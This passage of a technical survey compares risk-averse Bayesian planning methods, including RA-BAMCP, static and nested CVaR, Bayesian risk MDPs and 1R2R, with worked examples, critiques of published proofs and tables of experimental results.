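The planner, RA-BAMCP (risk-averse Bayes-adaptive Monte Carlo planning), searches for good strategies in this game without listing all histories. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many episodes from the current state and explores promising branches more often. The tree repeats three layers of nodes.

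At an agent node, the search picks the action with the highest value estimate plus a bonus for actions it has rarely tried. At an adversary node, it picks the factors with the lowest estimate minus such a bonus. At a chance node, it computes the posterior for the history so far and draws the next state from the altered probabilities. At the edge of the tree, a simple default policy plays out the rest of the episode, and the search uses the result to update the estimates along the path.

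The adversary's choice is continuous, so the search can't try every option. Progressive widening starts with one set of factors at a node and adds another whenever N^0.2 reaches the number already there, where N is the number of visits. A node with 100,000 visits gets only about ten sets, so each must be chosen well. Bayesian optimisation chooses new sets by fitting a Gaussian process (a smooth random function) to the estimated values of the sets tried so far, then picking the set with the lowest predicted value minus twice the predicted standard deviation.

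In an ablation, Rigter and colleagues replaced these guesses with random ones and doubled the number of simulations to compensate. In the driving task, the average of the worst 3% of outcomes fell from 23.51 to 16.06 at α = 0.03, but the average of the worst 20% fell only from 27.76 to 26.84 at α = 0.2. Good guesses matter more at small α, where the adversary has a wider range to search.

According to Proposition 3, the procedure will, with high probability, eventually try factors close to the most harmful ones. The proof has a gap. It applies a theorem about a certain class of very smooth functions to the value, on the grounds that the value is continuous. Functions in this class can approximate any continuous function, but not every continuous function belongs to it, and values in problems of this kind typically have kinks.

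RA-BAMCP also can't use root sampling, a shortcut in its risk-neutral predecessor, BAMCP. BAMCP draws one model from the posterior at the root of the tree and uses it for a whole simulated episode. Over many simulations, histories appear with the right frequencies, and the program never has to calculate a posterior inside the tree. Root sampling fails with an adversary because the adversary's factors must average 1 under T⁺, so the program has to compute T⁺ at every node. This takes little computation for Dirichlet priors, where updating means adding to a count, but the requirement rules out complicated priors.

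### Six losses in a row

Rigter and colleagues tested the planner on the betting and driving tasks used earlier to illustrate the tail level. They compared it with BAMCP and three other methods. Two of these apply Chow and colleagues' value iteration, a form of dynamic programming, one to the Bayes-adaptive MDP and the other to the average model. The third is a policy gradient method that trains on the worst simulated episodes. Its policy can adapt during an episode because it takes as input a weight for each of 25 sampled models, which Bayes' rule updates at each step. The table gives the average return in the worst 3% and 20% of the test episodes. Every method except BAMCP optimised for the tail level in the column heading.

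| Planner | Betting, worst 3% | Betting, worst 20% | Driving, worst 3% | Driving, worst 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RA-BAMCP | 9.98 | 20.09 | 23.51 | 27.76 |
| Value iteration, Bayes-adaptive MDP | 10.00 | 20.77 | too slow | too slow |
| Value iteration, average model | 0.00 | 19.33 | 20.65 | 20.42 |
| Policy gradient | 2.90 | 19.85 | 23.92 | 24.70 |
| BAMCP (risk-neutral) | 0.00 | 17.07 | 5.56 | 21.46 |

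In the betting game, the agent can stake at most 10 units in each of the six rounds. At α = 0.03, RA-BAMCP protects its starting money by hardly betting. The planner that uses the average model also maximises CVaR at the same α, but it loses everything in the worst 3% of episodes.

The prior explains the difference. The probability of winning a round follows a beta distribution (a Dirichlet distribution for two outcomes) with counts 10/11 for a win and 1/11 for a loss. These counts are so small that a single result changes the posterior drastically. The probability of losing the first round is 1/11, or 9%. After one loss the counts are 10/11 and 12/11, so the probability of losing the next round is 6/11, or 55%. After further losses it rises to 70%, 77%, 82% and 85%. Six straight losses have a probability of

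(1/11) × (12/22) × (23/33) × (34/44) × (45/55) × (56/66) ≈ 1.9%.

Under the average model, each round is lost with probability 1/11 regardless of earlier results, so the probability of six losses is (1/11)⁶, or about 0.00006%. The probability of at least five losses in six rounds is 3.8% under the prior but 0.003% under the average model. For an agent that bets in every round, the worst 3% of outcomes under the prior thus consists largely of losing streaks to which the average model gives almost no probability. Making a planner that uses the average model more cautious about chance therefore does not help much.

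At α = 0.2 the tail includes many milder episodes, and the choice of method matters much less. The four methods that optimise CVaR score between 19.33 and 20.77, with standard errors of about 1, so the experiment does not show which is best.

### The drive and its computing time

In the driving task, crossing each road section can be fast, medium or slow, and each road type has a Dirichlet prior over these three outcomes with counts 1, 1 and 0.4.

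| Road type | Fast | Medium | Slow | Expected time at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 1 | 2 | 18 | 4.25 |
| Main road | 2 | 4 | 13 | 4.67 |
| Street | 4 | 5 | 11 | 5.58 |
| Lane | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7.17 |

After one slow section of highway, the probability of another rises from 17% to 41%, and the expected time per section rises to 8.29, which is longer than a lane takes. Even a risk-neutral planner that learns will then leave the highway, but it has already lost 18 units of time. RA-BAMCP also takes this first loss into account.

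At α = 0.2, value iteration on the average model, which avoids risk but does not learn during the episode, did no better in the tail (20.42) than BAMCP, which learns but does not try to avoid risk (21.46). On this task, learning helped at least as much as caution, and RA-BAMCP gained from combining the two. At α = 0.03, the policy gradient did slightly better than RA-BAMCP, though its weaker results at α = 0.2 suggest that it sometimes gets stuck in a poor local optimum.

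Rigter and colleagues describe RA-BAMCP as needing much less computation than value iteration on the Bayes-adaptive MDP. In the betting game, value iteration took 8,620 seconds, while RA-BAMCP took 18 seconds per episode at α = 0.03 and 79 seconds at α = 0.2. But RA-BAMCP searches anew in every episode, so at α = 0.2 its total computation time exceeds that of value iteration after about 110 episodes. In the driving task at α = 0.2, RA-BAMCP took 205 seconds per episode and BAMCP took 74. The policy gradient took about ten hours to train, which is as long as RA-BAMCP takes for about 180 episodes. Tree search is better suited to an agent that acts rarely and has minutes to compute than to a taxi at a junction.

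### The fault in the decomposition

Proposition 2 depends on a result that turned out to be wrong. For a fixed policy, one can split the CVaR of a return according to the next state:

CVaR_α(G) = min over ξ of Σ P(s′) · ξ(s′) · CVaR_{α·ξ(s′)}(G | s′).

This is correct, but Chow and colleagues also let the agent choose the best action separately for every state and every value of y. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) shows with a small counterexample that this can overstate the best CVaR, however finely a program divides the range of y. The paper lists the Bayes-adaptive version by Rigter and colleagues among the methods that are not optimal as claimed.

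Their counterexample has a random starting state, which can just as well stand for the model. Suppose that two models are equally likely and the first observation reveals which one is true. In the first model, the agent can accept a gamble that returns −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6, or decline it and get 0. In the second model it gets 10. At α = 0.5, an agent that declines has a CVaR of 0. For an agent that gambles, the worst half contains all the losses and some of the 10s, so its CVaR is

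(0.2 × (−50) + 0.3 × 10)/0.5 = −14.

The best policy therefore declines, and the right answer is 0.

Suppose the adversary changes the probability of the first model from one half to q. Then y in the first model is 0.5 × q/0.5 = q, by the budget rule. The agent accepts the gamble if q is above 0.6, because the gamble's CVaR at level y is then positive, and declines if q is below 0.6. The adversary does best at q = 0.6, where the first model is worth 0 whether or not the agent accepts, and the game is worth 0.4 × 10 = 4.

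No real policy achieves 4. In the game, the agent can see from y how far the adversary has shifted the probabilities, and it adjusts its action to match. A real policy has one rule for the first model, and CVaR applies the q that is most harmful to that rule, which is q = 1 if the agent declines and q = 0.4 if it gambles. At q = 0.6 the two actions are tied. A program that breaks the tie in favour of the gamble reports a CVaR of 4, but the actual CVaR of its policy is −14.

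The proof of Proposition 2 does not account for this because it compares histories with and without the adversary under the same policy, although a policy that depends on y behaves differently against different adversaries. RA-BAMCP has the same weakness, since each agent node in its tree lies below one choice of factors.

The split is still valid for evaluating a fixed policy that does not look at y. The scores in the table come from simulated episodes, so they measure what the policies achieved, whatever the theory behind them. If a program solves the game accurately, the game's value is never below the best possible CVaR, so the optimum lies between the simulated score of any policy and that value. However, better search is no longer guaranteed to lead to the best policy. For example, the 20.77 from value iteration in the betting game is a good score but not a proven optimum. Hau and colleagues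 also proved that a similar split does work for choosing policies by VaR, because there the weights enter through a maximum, which can change places with the agent's own maximum.

In *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, Godbout and Durand (2025) traced the error to the gap between a policy's calculated value and its true CVaR. They also found an MDP in which no single policy over states and budgets is optimal for every starting level, because different levels require conflicting actions. This undermines an apparent advantage of Chow and colleagues' method, that it finds the best policies for all tail levels in one run. Godbout and Durand advise training a separate policy for each level of interest.

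### Aiming at a threshold

An older method avoids the fault. Bäuerle and Ott, in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria* (2011), reduced the CVaR problem to an ordinary MDP with an extended state ("average value-at-risk" is another name for CVaR). In terms of rewards, the method starts from the threshold form:

max over x of { x − (1/α) · min over π of E[(x − G)⁺] }.

The planner chooses both the policy and the threshold x to maximise the result, so it can optimise them in either order. There is no adversary whose move the agent could see.

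For a fixed x, the planner has to minimise the expected shortfall. It adds to the state the amount w that is still missing, which starts at x and falls by each reward. At the end of the episode, the cost is w if w is positive and zero otherwise. Before the end, the lowest expected cost satisfies

U(s, w) = min over a of E[U(s′, w − R(s, a))],

which is an ordinary Bellman equation. The planner solves it for many thresholds and keeps the one with the highest x − U(s₀, x)/α. In the counterexample, every threshold from 0 to 10 gives the correct value of 0, with a policy that declines the gamble.

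When an agent can no longer reach the threshold, minimising its expected shortfall is the same as maximising its expected return, so it is risk-neutral, as it was in the game once y had risen to 1. Once an agent has secured the threshold, its expected shortfall is zero, and a second objective such as the mean return can decide what it does.

Researchers turned to budgets because w is continuous and has no natural bounds, while y always lies between 0 and 1. Hau and colleagues confirm that their counterexample does not affect methods that track the accumulated reward. In Bayes-adaptive problems, tracking it may add little or no computation, because a state that contains the full history already determines the rewards so far. In the betting game, which Rigter and colleagues adapted from a casino example by Bäuerle and Ott, the final amount is a whole number between 0 and 70. The round, the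 wins and losses so far and the money in hand form a few thousand combinations. A program could therefore solve the game exactly for all 71 thresholds, and readers could then see how close the scores in the table are to the optimum.

The threshold x also makes root sampling possible again, because once x is fixed the planner maximises an ordinary expectation, as BAMCP does, but with a different reward at the end of the episode. The planner would have to repeat the search for several values of x. Rigter and colleagues did not include such a planner in their comparison.

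*Markov decision processes with risk-sensitive criteria* (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2024) reviews "optimised certainty equivalents", a family of criteria that includes CVaR and the exponential utility measure. Each criterion in the family has a free threshold of this kind.

### A tail over a finite set of models

Sharma and colleagues also plan for an agent that learns as it acts, but they average over the randomness within each model before taking the tail (objective (a)). Their algorithm, RAMCP, assumes a finite list of models. In their game, described earlier, the adversary chooses the weights only once, and the agent never learns what they are.

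RAMCP solves this game by "fictitious play", in which each side repeatedly responds to the other's average behaviour so far. In the earlier example, two actions each return 10 in only one of two equally likely models. At α = 0.5 the adversary can make either model certain. When the agent favours one action, the adversary chooses the model in which that action fails, and the agent then moves to the other action. Both sides keep switching, but the agent's average behaviour settles at one half for each action, which returns 5 in both models.

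In each round, the program simulates the agent's behaviour in every model and finds the adversary's response with a small linear programme. It reweights the results in one search tree instead of solving a new Bayes-adaptive problem every time. Sharma and colleagues proved that one version, RAMCP-F, converges to an optimal policy. A faster version, RAMCP-I, updates its estimates step by step. It has no such proof, but it gave similar results in their experiments.

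RAMCP does not share the budget method's fault. The expected return is linear in the adversary's weights and in the agent's probabilities of choosing each policy, so by the minimax theorem the optimal value is the same whether the agent or the adversary moves first. This requires that the agent be free to randomise.

In the larger of two experiments, a patient has one of 20 health levels, from death to full health, and starts at the fourth lowest. An agent chooses one of three treatments at each of four steps. The patient has one of 15 possible response profiles, one with a prior probability of 0.25 and the others with about 0.054 each. Sharma and colleagues tested the policies while shifting the true probabilities of the profiles away from the prior. The policy for α = 1 had the highest expected return under the prior, but its performance fell quickly as the probabilities shifted. The policy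 for α = 0.2 was less sensitive to the shifts but had a lower expected return under the prior. The policy for α = 0.6 gained some robustness with a small loss of expected return. Policies trained on an exponential transformation of the reward, a common shortcut to risk aversion, did worse across all the shifted distributions.

RAMCP's main limitation is that it requires a finite list of models. It simulates every action at every step in every model, so its computation grows in proportion to the number of models and exponentially with the horizon. RA-BAMCP can use a continuous Dirichlet prior and concentrates its search on promising branches, but it has no comparable guarantee.

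### Towards larger problems

All of these experiments use at most ten steps and a handful of actions. Rigter and colleagues suggested scaling up with either a neural network that guides the tree search, as in the Go program AlphaGo, or a deep-learning version of their policy gradient. The policy gradient seems safer because it estimates the CVaR of whole episodes directly and does not depend on the faulty decomposition.

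In his thesis, Rigter classes RA-BAMCP as a method for small, discrete problems. The later chapters use neural networks and cover learning from fixed datasets and from demonstrations. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* also combines CVaR with an agent that keeps learning, but it uses posterior sampling instead of tree search, and the nested criterion of Bayesian risk MDPs instead of static CVaR.

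## Bayesian risk MDPs: applying the tail at every step

Static CVaR is applied once, to an episode's total result, so a planner has to track a budget or threshold at every step. The nested criterion applies CVaR at each step, to the value of what follows. This makes ordinary dynamic programming possible, but the resulting value is generally not the CVaR of the total result. A decision problem with this criterion is a Bayesian risk MDP, which extends Bayesian risk optimisation from single decisions to sequences of decisions.

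### One decision with an unknown distribution

Suppose a shop orders a quantity x of some product and then faces a random demand ξ. The distribution of ξ depends on an unknown parameter θ, and past sales give a posterior over θ. For each θ, the order has an expected reward H(x, θ) = E[r(x, ξ) | θ]. Bayesian risk optimisation chooses x to maximise

ρ over θ of H(x, θ),

where ρ is a risk measure applied to the posterior. If ρ is CVaR, this is CVaR over models (objective (a)) for a problem with one step.

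Zhou and Xie proposed the framework in 2015, and *A Bayesian Risk Approach to Data-driven Stochastic Optimization* (Wu, Zhu and Zhou, 2016) worked out its statistical properties for four choices of ρ: the mean, the mean with a penalty for variance, VaR and CVaR. The framework was intended as a middle ground between two common approaches. The first estimates the distribution and treats the estimate as the truth, but *Solving Bayesian Risk Optimization via Nested Stochastic Gradient Estimation* (2020) points out that even the exact optimum for the estimate can perform poorly under the true distribution. The second, distributionally robust optimisation, plans for the worst distribution in a chosen set and can be far too cautious if the set is badly chosen.

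With n observations and n large, Wu and colleagues show that the CVaR objective is approximately

E[H(x, θ)] − (φ(Φ⁻¹(α))/α) · σₓ/√n.

The multiplier is the one from the earlier table for normally distributed model values. The quantity σₓ is large when the expected reward of x is sensitive to θ and a single observation gives little information about θ. Since σₓ/√n is also proportional to the width of a confidence interval for the true expected reward, the decision-maker trades average performance against how accurately the data determine it.

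For example, a gambler can stake x on a bet that wins 2x with unknown probability θ and otherwise loses x. The expected profit is x(3θ − 1), so the bet is worth taking if θ is above 1/3. Suppose the estimate of θ from ten past bets is 0.45. The expected profit is then 0.35x, and σₓ/√n = 3x√(0.45 × 0.55)/√10, or about 0.47x. At α = 0.6, the multiplier is 0.64 and CVaR is about 0.05x, so the gambler stakes as much as possible. At α = 0.5, the multiplier is 0.80 and CVaR is about −0.03x, so the gambler stakes nothing.

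### The recursion

*Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes* (Lin, Ren and Zhou, 2021) extends this to a sequence of decisions. At each step t, the agent is in state s, takes action a and observes a random outcome ξ, whose distribution depends on the unknown θ. Known rules determine the reward and the next state s′ from s, a and ξ, so each θ corresponds to one model. The agent then uses Bayes' rule to update its posterior from μ to μ′.

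Written for rewards instead of the paper's costs, the value of a state and a posterior is

V_t(s, μ) = max over a of CVaR_α over θ of E[ R_t(s, a, ξ) + V_{t+1}(s′, μ′) | θ ],

where θ follows μ. Each step thus applies CVaR over models to the reward plus the continuation value. At α = 1 this is the ordinary Bellman equation of the Bayes-adaptive MDP.

Nesting gives a Bellman equation because the planner works backwards from the end and calculates the CVaR at step t from V_{t+1}, which it already knows for every next state and posterior. A higher continuation value never lowers the CVaR at step t, so the planner can choose the best action for each state and posterior separately. Static CVaR has no such recursion in (s, μ) alone, because whether an outcome belongs to the worst fraction depends on earlier rewards and on what happens in other branches.

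In this formulation, the agent also never has to sacrifice return to gather information, unlike the planners in the previous section. The distribution of ξ does not depend on the action, and the agent observes ξ after every step, so it learns the same amount about ξ whatever it does. For example, a gambler who stakes nothing still sees whether the bet would have won.

### Time consistency and its price

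Lin and colleagues give time consistency as the main reason for nesting. A criterion is time-consistent if the plan that is best at the start is still best, by the same criterion, after new information arrives.

Suppose an agent faces four equally likely models, with α = 0.5. It first sees a signal, which is red in models 1 and 2 and green in models 3 and 4. After green, it receives 10 whatever it does. After red, it can choose a risky action, which returns 0 in model 1 and 8 in model 2, or a safe action, which returns 3 in both. Before the signal, the worst half consists of models 1 and 2, where the risky action averages 4 and the safe one 3, so the best static plan is to choose the risky action after red. But once the signal is red, only models 1 and 2 remain, and the worst half is model 1. An agent that applies CVaR again here prefers the safe action.

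The nested planner accounts for this in advance. It assigns a value of 3 to a red signal, so it plans the safe action from the start and keeps to it. As a result, it averages only 3 over the worst half of the original models, although 4 was achievable. An agent with a static criterion can also keep to its plan if it carries its budget forward, as in the previous section. In this example, its tail level would rise to 1 after red, and it would still choose the risky action. The inconsistency arises only if the agent replans with the original α.

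### A task with ten safe steps

The previous example may suggest that nesting is always more cautious than a static tail. A task without any decisions shows that it isn't. Success requires ten safe steps in a row and has value 1, while failure has value 0. Each step is safe with probability 1 in the good model and 0.8 in the bad one, and the two models are equally likely at the start. At α = 0.75 the criteria give these values:

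| Criterion | Value |
|---|---|
| Bayesian mean | 0.554 |
| Nested CVaR, posterior updated after each step | 0.450 |
| Static CVaR over models | 0.405 |
| Nested CVaR, posterior never updated | 0.239 |

The bad model has a value of 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.107, and the good one has a value of 1. Their average is 0.554. The static tail is the worst 75%, which contains all of the bad model's probability and half of the good model's, so its average is (0.5 × 0.107 + 0.25 × 1)/0.75 = 0.405.

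For the nested criterion, let b be the current posterior probability of the bad model. CVaR raises it to b/α, or to 1 if b/α is larger. The continuation value after a safe step depends only on the new posterior, so it is the same number in both models, and the recursion becomes

V_t(b) = (1 − 0.2 · min(1, b/α)) · V_{t+1}(b′), with b′ = 0.8b/(1 − 0.2b).

The first factor is 0.867. A safe step then lowers the posterior b from 0.5 to 0.444, so the second factor is 0.881. Multiplying all ten factors gives 0.450. If b stays at 0.5, every factor is 0.867 and the product is 0.239.

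The static value is also a product of ten factors, so the two criteria are easy to compare. The table shows the probability of the bad model under each criterion before a given step, if all earlier steps were safe.

| Step | Actual posterior | Nested, updated | Static | Nested, never updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 0.444 | 0.593 | 0.615 | 0.667 |
| 5 | 0.291 | 0.387 | 0.450 | 0.667 |
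| 10 | 0.118 | 0.158 | 0.212 | 0.667 |

The static criterion doubles the odds on the bad model at the start, and the doubling persists through every later update. The nested criterion returns to the actual posterior at each step and multiplies the probability of the bad model by 4/3, which raises the odds by only slightly more than a third once that probability is small. In this task, the nested value with updates is higher than the static value at every tail level between about 0.12 and 1, and the two are equal below that.

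When the posterior is never updated, most of the pessimism comes from ignoring the evidence of earlier safe steps, as in the example from Benyamine and colleagues, rather than from CVaR. Even without CVaR, using the average failure probability of 0.1 at every step gives a probability of ten safe steps of 0.9¹⁰, or 0.349, which is already below the static CVaR.

The 0.405 is the average probability of success over the worst 75% of the models, but the 0.450 is not an average over any fixed fraction of them. A planner can use nested values to compare policies, but an operator shouldn't read them as a forecast of performance in bad cases.

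### The published inequality

Lin and colleagues compare the two criteria with an inequality for a problem with two decisions. In terms of rewards, it states that the nested value is at most

CVaR_α over θ of E[ R₀ + E[R₁ | ξ₀] | θ ].

The inner expectation is the mean of the second reward under the updated posterior predictive distribution. The inequality holds because the nested criterion takes a CVaR at the second step where this expression takes a mean, and CVaR is never above the mean.

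The paper then treats the expression as the static criterion. This would be correct only if the second reward followed the posterior predictive distribution even in the models that make up the tail. Under static CVaR over models, the same θ governs both steps, so a bad model lowers the reward at both. In the ten-step task, taking the tail at the first step and averaging over the posterior afterwards gives 0.867 × 0.615 = 0.533. The nested value of 0.450 is below this, but the inequality does not relate the nested value to the static value of 0.405.

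In the sentence after the inequality, Lin and colleagues conclude the reverse of what they derived, that the static criterion always leads to a higher expected cost than the nested one. Neither order holds in general. The nested value is lower than the static value in the example with the red and green signals (3 against 4) and higher in the ten-step task.

### Keeping one function per action

The recursion is still difficult to solve, because the posterior takes a continuous range of values. Lin and colleagues adapted an idea from problems with hidden states. They use the threshold form of CVaR, with a threshold x at each step. For fixed thresholds, the value of a posterior is found by averaging each of several functions of the state and θ over that posterior and taking the highest average. The number of functions grows quickly with the number of steps, because the agent may continue differently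 after each possible outcome. A gambler with five possible stakes and two outcomes per round needs 5 functions for the last round, 125 for the last two, 78,125 for the last three and about 30 billion for the last four.

Their approximation keeps one function per action at every step:

w_a(s, θ) = x − ( x − E[R_t | θ] − max over a′ of E[w_{a′}(s′, θ) | θ] )⁺/α.

The program calculates these functions backwards from the last step, adjusts all the thresholds by gradient descent, then repeats both steps. While acting, the agent averages each w_a over its current posterior and takes the action with the highest average, so it still responds to what it observes.

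The paper's Theorem 4.4 cannot be true in general. It states that the approximate cost is an upper bound on the optimal cost, which in terms of rewards means that the approximation never overstates the optimal nested value. The formula does lower the value by fixing the next action before the agent sees the outcome ξ, but it also raises the value by choosing that action separately for every θ, as if the agent knew the true model.

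A small case shows that the second effect can outweigh the first. The gambler plays two rounds with a stake of 0 or 1, and the probability of winning is 0.1 or 0.9 with equal prior probability. At α = 0.95, the exact recursion gives 1.130, while the approximation gives at least 1.195 with its best thresholds.

In their betting tests, Lin and colleagues found that the approximate cost was above the near-exact one, as the theorem predicts. The relative gap ranged from 0% to 33% across eleven priors, though they call the difference small. The approximation was much faster, taking 5 seconds instead of 66 for the betting problem and 225 instead of 2,951 for an inventory problem.

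### Six rounds of betting

In the betting experiment, the gambler plays six rounds and stakes 0, 1, 2, 3 or 5 each time. As in the example above, a win pays twice the stake. The gambler considers six possible win rates between 0.1 and 0.9, starts with a uniform prior and updates it on N past bets. The true rate is 0.45, so always staking 5 earns 10.5 on average, the most any policy can achieve.

Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100 independent data sets. Their confidence level of 0.4 corresponds to α = 0.6. The table gives the mean profit, with the variance in brackets. The paper reports costs, so a mean cost of −8.82 appears here as a profit of 8.82.

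| Policy | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested CVaR, α = 0.6, near-exact | 7.83 (14.67) | 8.82 (9.92) | 9.26 (7.51) |
| Nested CVaR, α = 0.6, approximate | 7.21 (15.44) | 8.26 (11.42) | 9.13 (7.73) |
| Fitted model | 5.88 (54.12) | 6.30 (26.46) | 9.45 (9.92) |
| Nested worst case | 2.12 (6.66) | 2.38 (7.02) | 1.15 (3.42) |
| Distributionally robust | 0.10 (1.09) | 0.00 (0.00) | 0.00 (0.00) |

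The fitted-model policy estimates the win rate once and treats the estimate as certain. With 10 data points, the estimate was below the break-even rate of 1/3 in 40 of the 100 data sets, and in those the policy never bet. Its mean of 6.30 and variance of 26.46 are exactly what a profit of 10.5 in 60 data sets and 0 in the other 40 would give. The variance in the table therefore measures how much a policy's expected profit depends on the data set. It excludes the randomness of the bets themselves, which alone would give six bets of 5 a variance of more than 300.

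The nested policy also did not bet at first in those 40 cases, but it began to bet later after observing more outcomes. Its advantage over the fitted model comes partly from this continued learning, which a risk-neutral Bayesian planner would share, but Lin and colleagues did not include one in the comparison. The 100 data sets were also unlucky for the fitted model. With a true rate of 0.45, about 27% of data sets should have three wins or fewer in ten bets, which would give the fitted model a mean profit of about 7.7.

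With 100 data points, the fitted model had a slightly higher mean profit. When the true win rate was 0.55, its mean profit was already about the same at N = 10 (17.95 against 17.83), though its variance was four times as large. In the inventory problem, where a warehouse restocks over six periods, the nested policy had a mean cost of 81.63, against 84.44 for the fitted model and 99.77 for the distributionally robust policy.

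The robust policy plans for the worst win rate among samples from the posterior. If the sample includes low rates, the best plan is not to bet. The nested worst-case policy should behave the same way, because no number of observed wins reduces the probability of a 10% win rate to exactly zero. Lin and colleagues attribute the nested policy's profit of 2.38 to the benefit of learning. Rounding is a more likely explanation, because their program stores posterior probabilities in steps of 0.1 and so can set an unlikely model's probability to zero.

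### Bounds from a finite set of posteriors

The approximation has no guarantee on the size of its error, and it works only for a fixed number of steps. Lin and Zhou (2025), in *Approximate Bilevel Difference Convex Programming for Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes*, deal with both limitations in a version with an infinite horizon and discounted costs. Their method works with a finite set of posteriors, which at first contains only the starting posterior and complete certainty about each model. It then repeats these steps:

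1. Solve an optimisation problem for the value of every state at every stored posterior. If an observation leads to a posterior outside the set, use a weighted average of the values at stored ones. The result is a lower bound on the optimal cost.
2. Turn the solution into a policy with finitely many internal states and calculate that policy's nested cost, which is an upper bound on the optimal cost.
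3. Stop if the two bounds are close enough. Otherwise, find the posteriors that the policy can reach in one step and add those farthest from the set.

Without CVaR, the first step would be a linear programme. CVaR adds a minimisation over the threshold, and its solution differs at each state and posterior. This puts one optimisation problem inside the constraints of another, which the method solves by repeatedly replacing the difficult terms with simpler convex ones. Lin and Zhou prove that the bounds come within any chosen distance of each other. The method requires a finite list of models, so a designer has to replace a continuous parameter with a grid of values.

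The experiment used a path-planning problem with 200 independent data sets of 10 observations each. The tails in the table are taken over the costs in those 200 runs. The paper's levels of 0.95 and 0.8 correspond to α = 0.05 and 0.2.

| Planner | Seconds per run | Mean cost | Average of worst 5% | Average of worst 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral (α = 1) | 969 | 70.06 | 85.72 | 82.06 |
| Nested CVaR, α = 0.2 | 2,546 | 66.02 | 79.97 | 75.50 |
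| Nested CVaR, α = 0.05 | 2,639 | 67.51 | 75.67 | 73.72 |
| Distributionally robust | 62 | 79.43 | 81.64 | 80.60 |
| Fitted model | 61 | 82.59 | 94.10 | 92.46 |

Both CVaR planners beat the risk-neutral Bayesian planner even on mean cost. If the true model were drawn from the prior in each run, an exact risk-neutral planner would have the lowest average cost by definition. But the true environment was the same in every run, and a cautious policy evidently suited it. The order could be different in another environment. With 1,000 observations, the risk-neutral planner had the lowest mean cost (64.15 against about 65.2), and the averages of the worst 5% differed by only 0.2.

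The planner with α = 0.05 also had a better average over the worst 20% of runs than the planner with α = 0.2. A per-step level of 0.2 does not target the worst fifth of final results, so a designer who cares about that fifth has to try several levels. Each run takes more than 40 minutes, so the search is slow even on a small problem.

### Per-step risk with learned models

Neither method scales to robots with continuous states. *One Risk to Rule Them All* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) applies the tail at every step in continuous state spaces by giving up updates to the posterior. Its algorithm, 1R2R, is for offline reinforcement learning. An agent that trains in a model learned from a fixed data set tends to choose actions that the data do not cover and for which the model wrongly predicts high rewards.

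1R2R trains several neural networks on the data and treats this ensemble as an approximate posterior. To simulate one step, the program draws a number of possible next states from the ensemble, ranks them by their estimated value and continues from one of the worst fraction α. A standard learning algorithm then improves the policy on a mixture of simulated and real data. Apart from this mixture, the value follows the recursion

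V(s) = R(s, a) + γ · CVaR_α over s′ of V(s′),

where γ is the discount factor and s′ comes from the average of the models in the ensemble.

Unlike a Bayesian risk MDP, this method keeps the posterior fixed during the episode and takes the tail over next states, so the tail includes chance as well as model uncertainty. In the ten-step task at α = 0.75, the average probability of failure per step is 0.1, the tail raises it to 0.133, and the value is again 0.239. At α = 0.1, the two kinds of tail give different values. A tail over models can at worst make the bad model certain at every step, which gives 0.107, whereas a tail over next states makes failure certain at the first step, which gives 0.

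For a simple case, Rigter and colleagues show how the two uncertainties combine. Suppose every model in the ensemble predicts a normal distribution with standard deviation σ_A for the next state, the models' means vary with standard deviation σ_E, and the value is linear in the next state with slope K. CVaR then subtracts

|K| · √(σ_E² + σ_A²) · φ(Φ⁻¹(α))/α

from the value at the average next state. Outside the data the networks disagree, σ_E is large, and the agent avoids the action. It also avoids actions with a large σ_A that the data cover well. A designer who wants caution about missing data but not about ordinary randomness can't get it from the single parameter α.

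Two ablations show how much each part contributes. One replaces the ensemble with a single network, and the other samples next states without favouring bad ones. In the first task, the agent must exchange currency before a deadline at a random exchange rate. In the second, it chooses drug doses for HIV patients. Higher scores are better.

| Version | Currency, mean | Currency, worst 10% | HIV, mean | HIV, worst 10% |
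|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full 1R2R with CVaR | 78.8 | 64.0 | 73.5 | 53.9 |
| Single network | 80.1 | 61.3 | 64.3 | 47.3 |
| No risk aversion | 99.7 | 31.4 | 56.7 | 41.2 |

In the currency task, risk aversion doubled the average of the worst tenth of outcomes and reduced the mean by a fifth. The ensemble made little difference, so nearly all of the effect came from caution about randomness. In the HIV task, risk aversion also improved the mean, although the scores of both reduced versions varied widely between training runs. On a standard set of simulated robots without randomness, risk aversion mainly kept the agent close to its data, and training without it diverged on several data sets.

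1R2R did worse on data that mix mediocre and expert behaviour. On one walking robot with strong random pushes, it scored 10.8 in the worst tenth of episodes, while a method that stays close to the recorded behaviour scored 60.2.

Rigter and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to measure success by a nested criterion, so they scored every method in the random tasks by static CVaR over whole episodes, at α = 0.1. They chose 1R2R's per-step risk level and the length of its simulated episodes by testing policies in the real task, and tuned the competing methods in the same way. A user with only a fixed data set could not run these tests, and would have no direct way to tell which per-step level gives the best results in the worst tenth of episodes.

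## How caution fades as data accumulate

1R2R leaves its posterior unchanged while it plans. The same simplification leads to an infinite-horizon Bayesian risk MDP that can be solved with ordinary dynamic programming. It also makes it possible to determine precisely how far the cautious value lies below the true one, and how quickly the gap closes as data accumulate.

### Planning with a fixed posterior

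Wang and Zhou, in *Bayesian Risk-Averse Q-Learning with Streaming Observations* (2023), give every pair of state and action its own Dirichlet posterior over the transition probabilities p. With known rewards and a discount factor γ, the best value satisfies

V(s) = max over a of CVaR_α over p of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′) V(s′) ],

where the sum runs over the next states s′. The posterior is a fixed input, not part of the state, so a problem with 16 states has 16 unknown values. In Lin and Zhou's version, the value depends on the state and on a posterior that changes during the plan, so there are infinitely many.

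The right-hand side turns any guess at V into a new guess. Suppose two guesses differ by at most d in every state. Under each p, their discounted averages over next states differ by at most γd. CVaR preserves this bound because it never falls when the values under all models rise, and it rises by c when they all rise by c. The maximum over actions preserves it too. Each update therefore multiplies the distance between the guesses by at most γ (the "contraction" property), so repeated updates lead to the same solution from any starting guess. At γ = 0.9, 44 updates reduce the error by a factor of at least 100. The same argument holds for VaR, which also has the two properties of CVaR used here.

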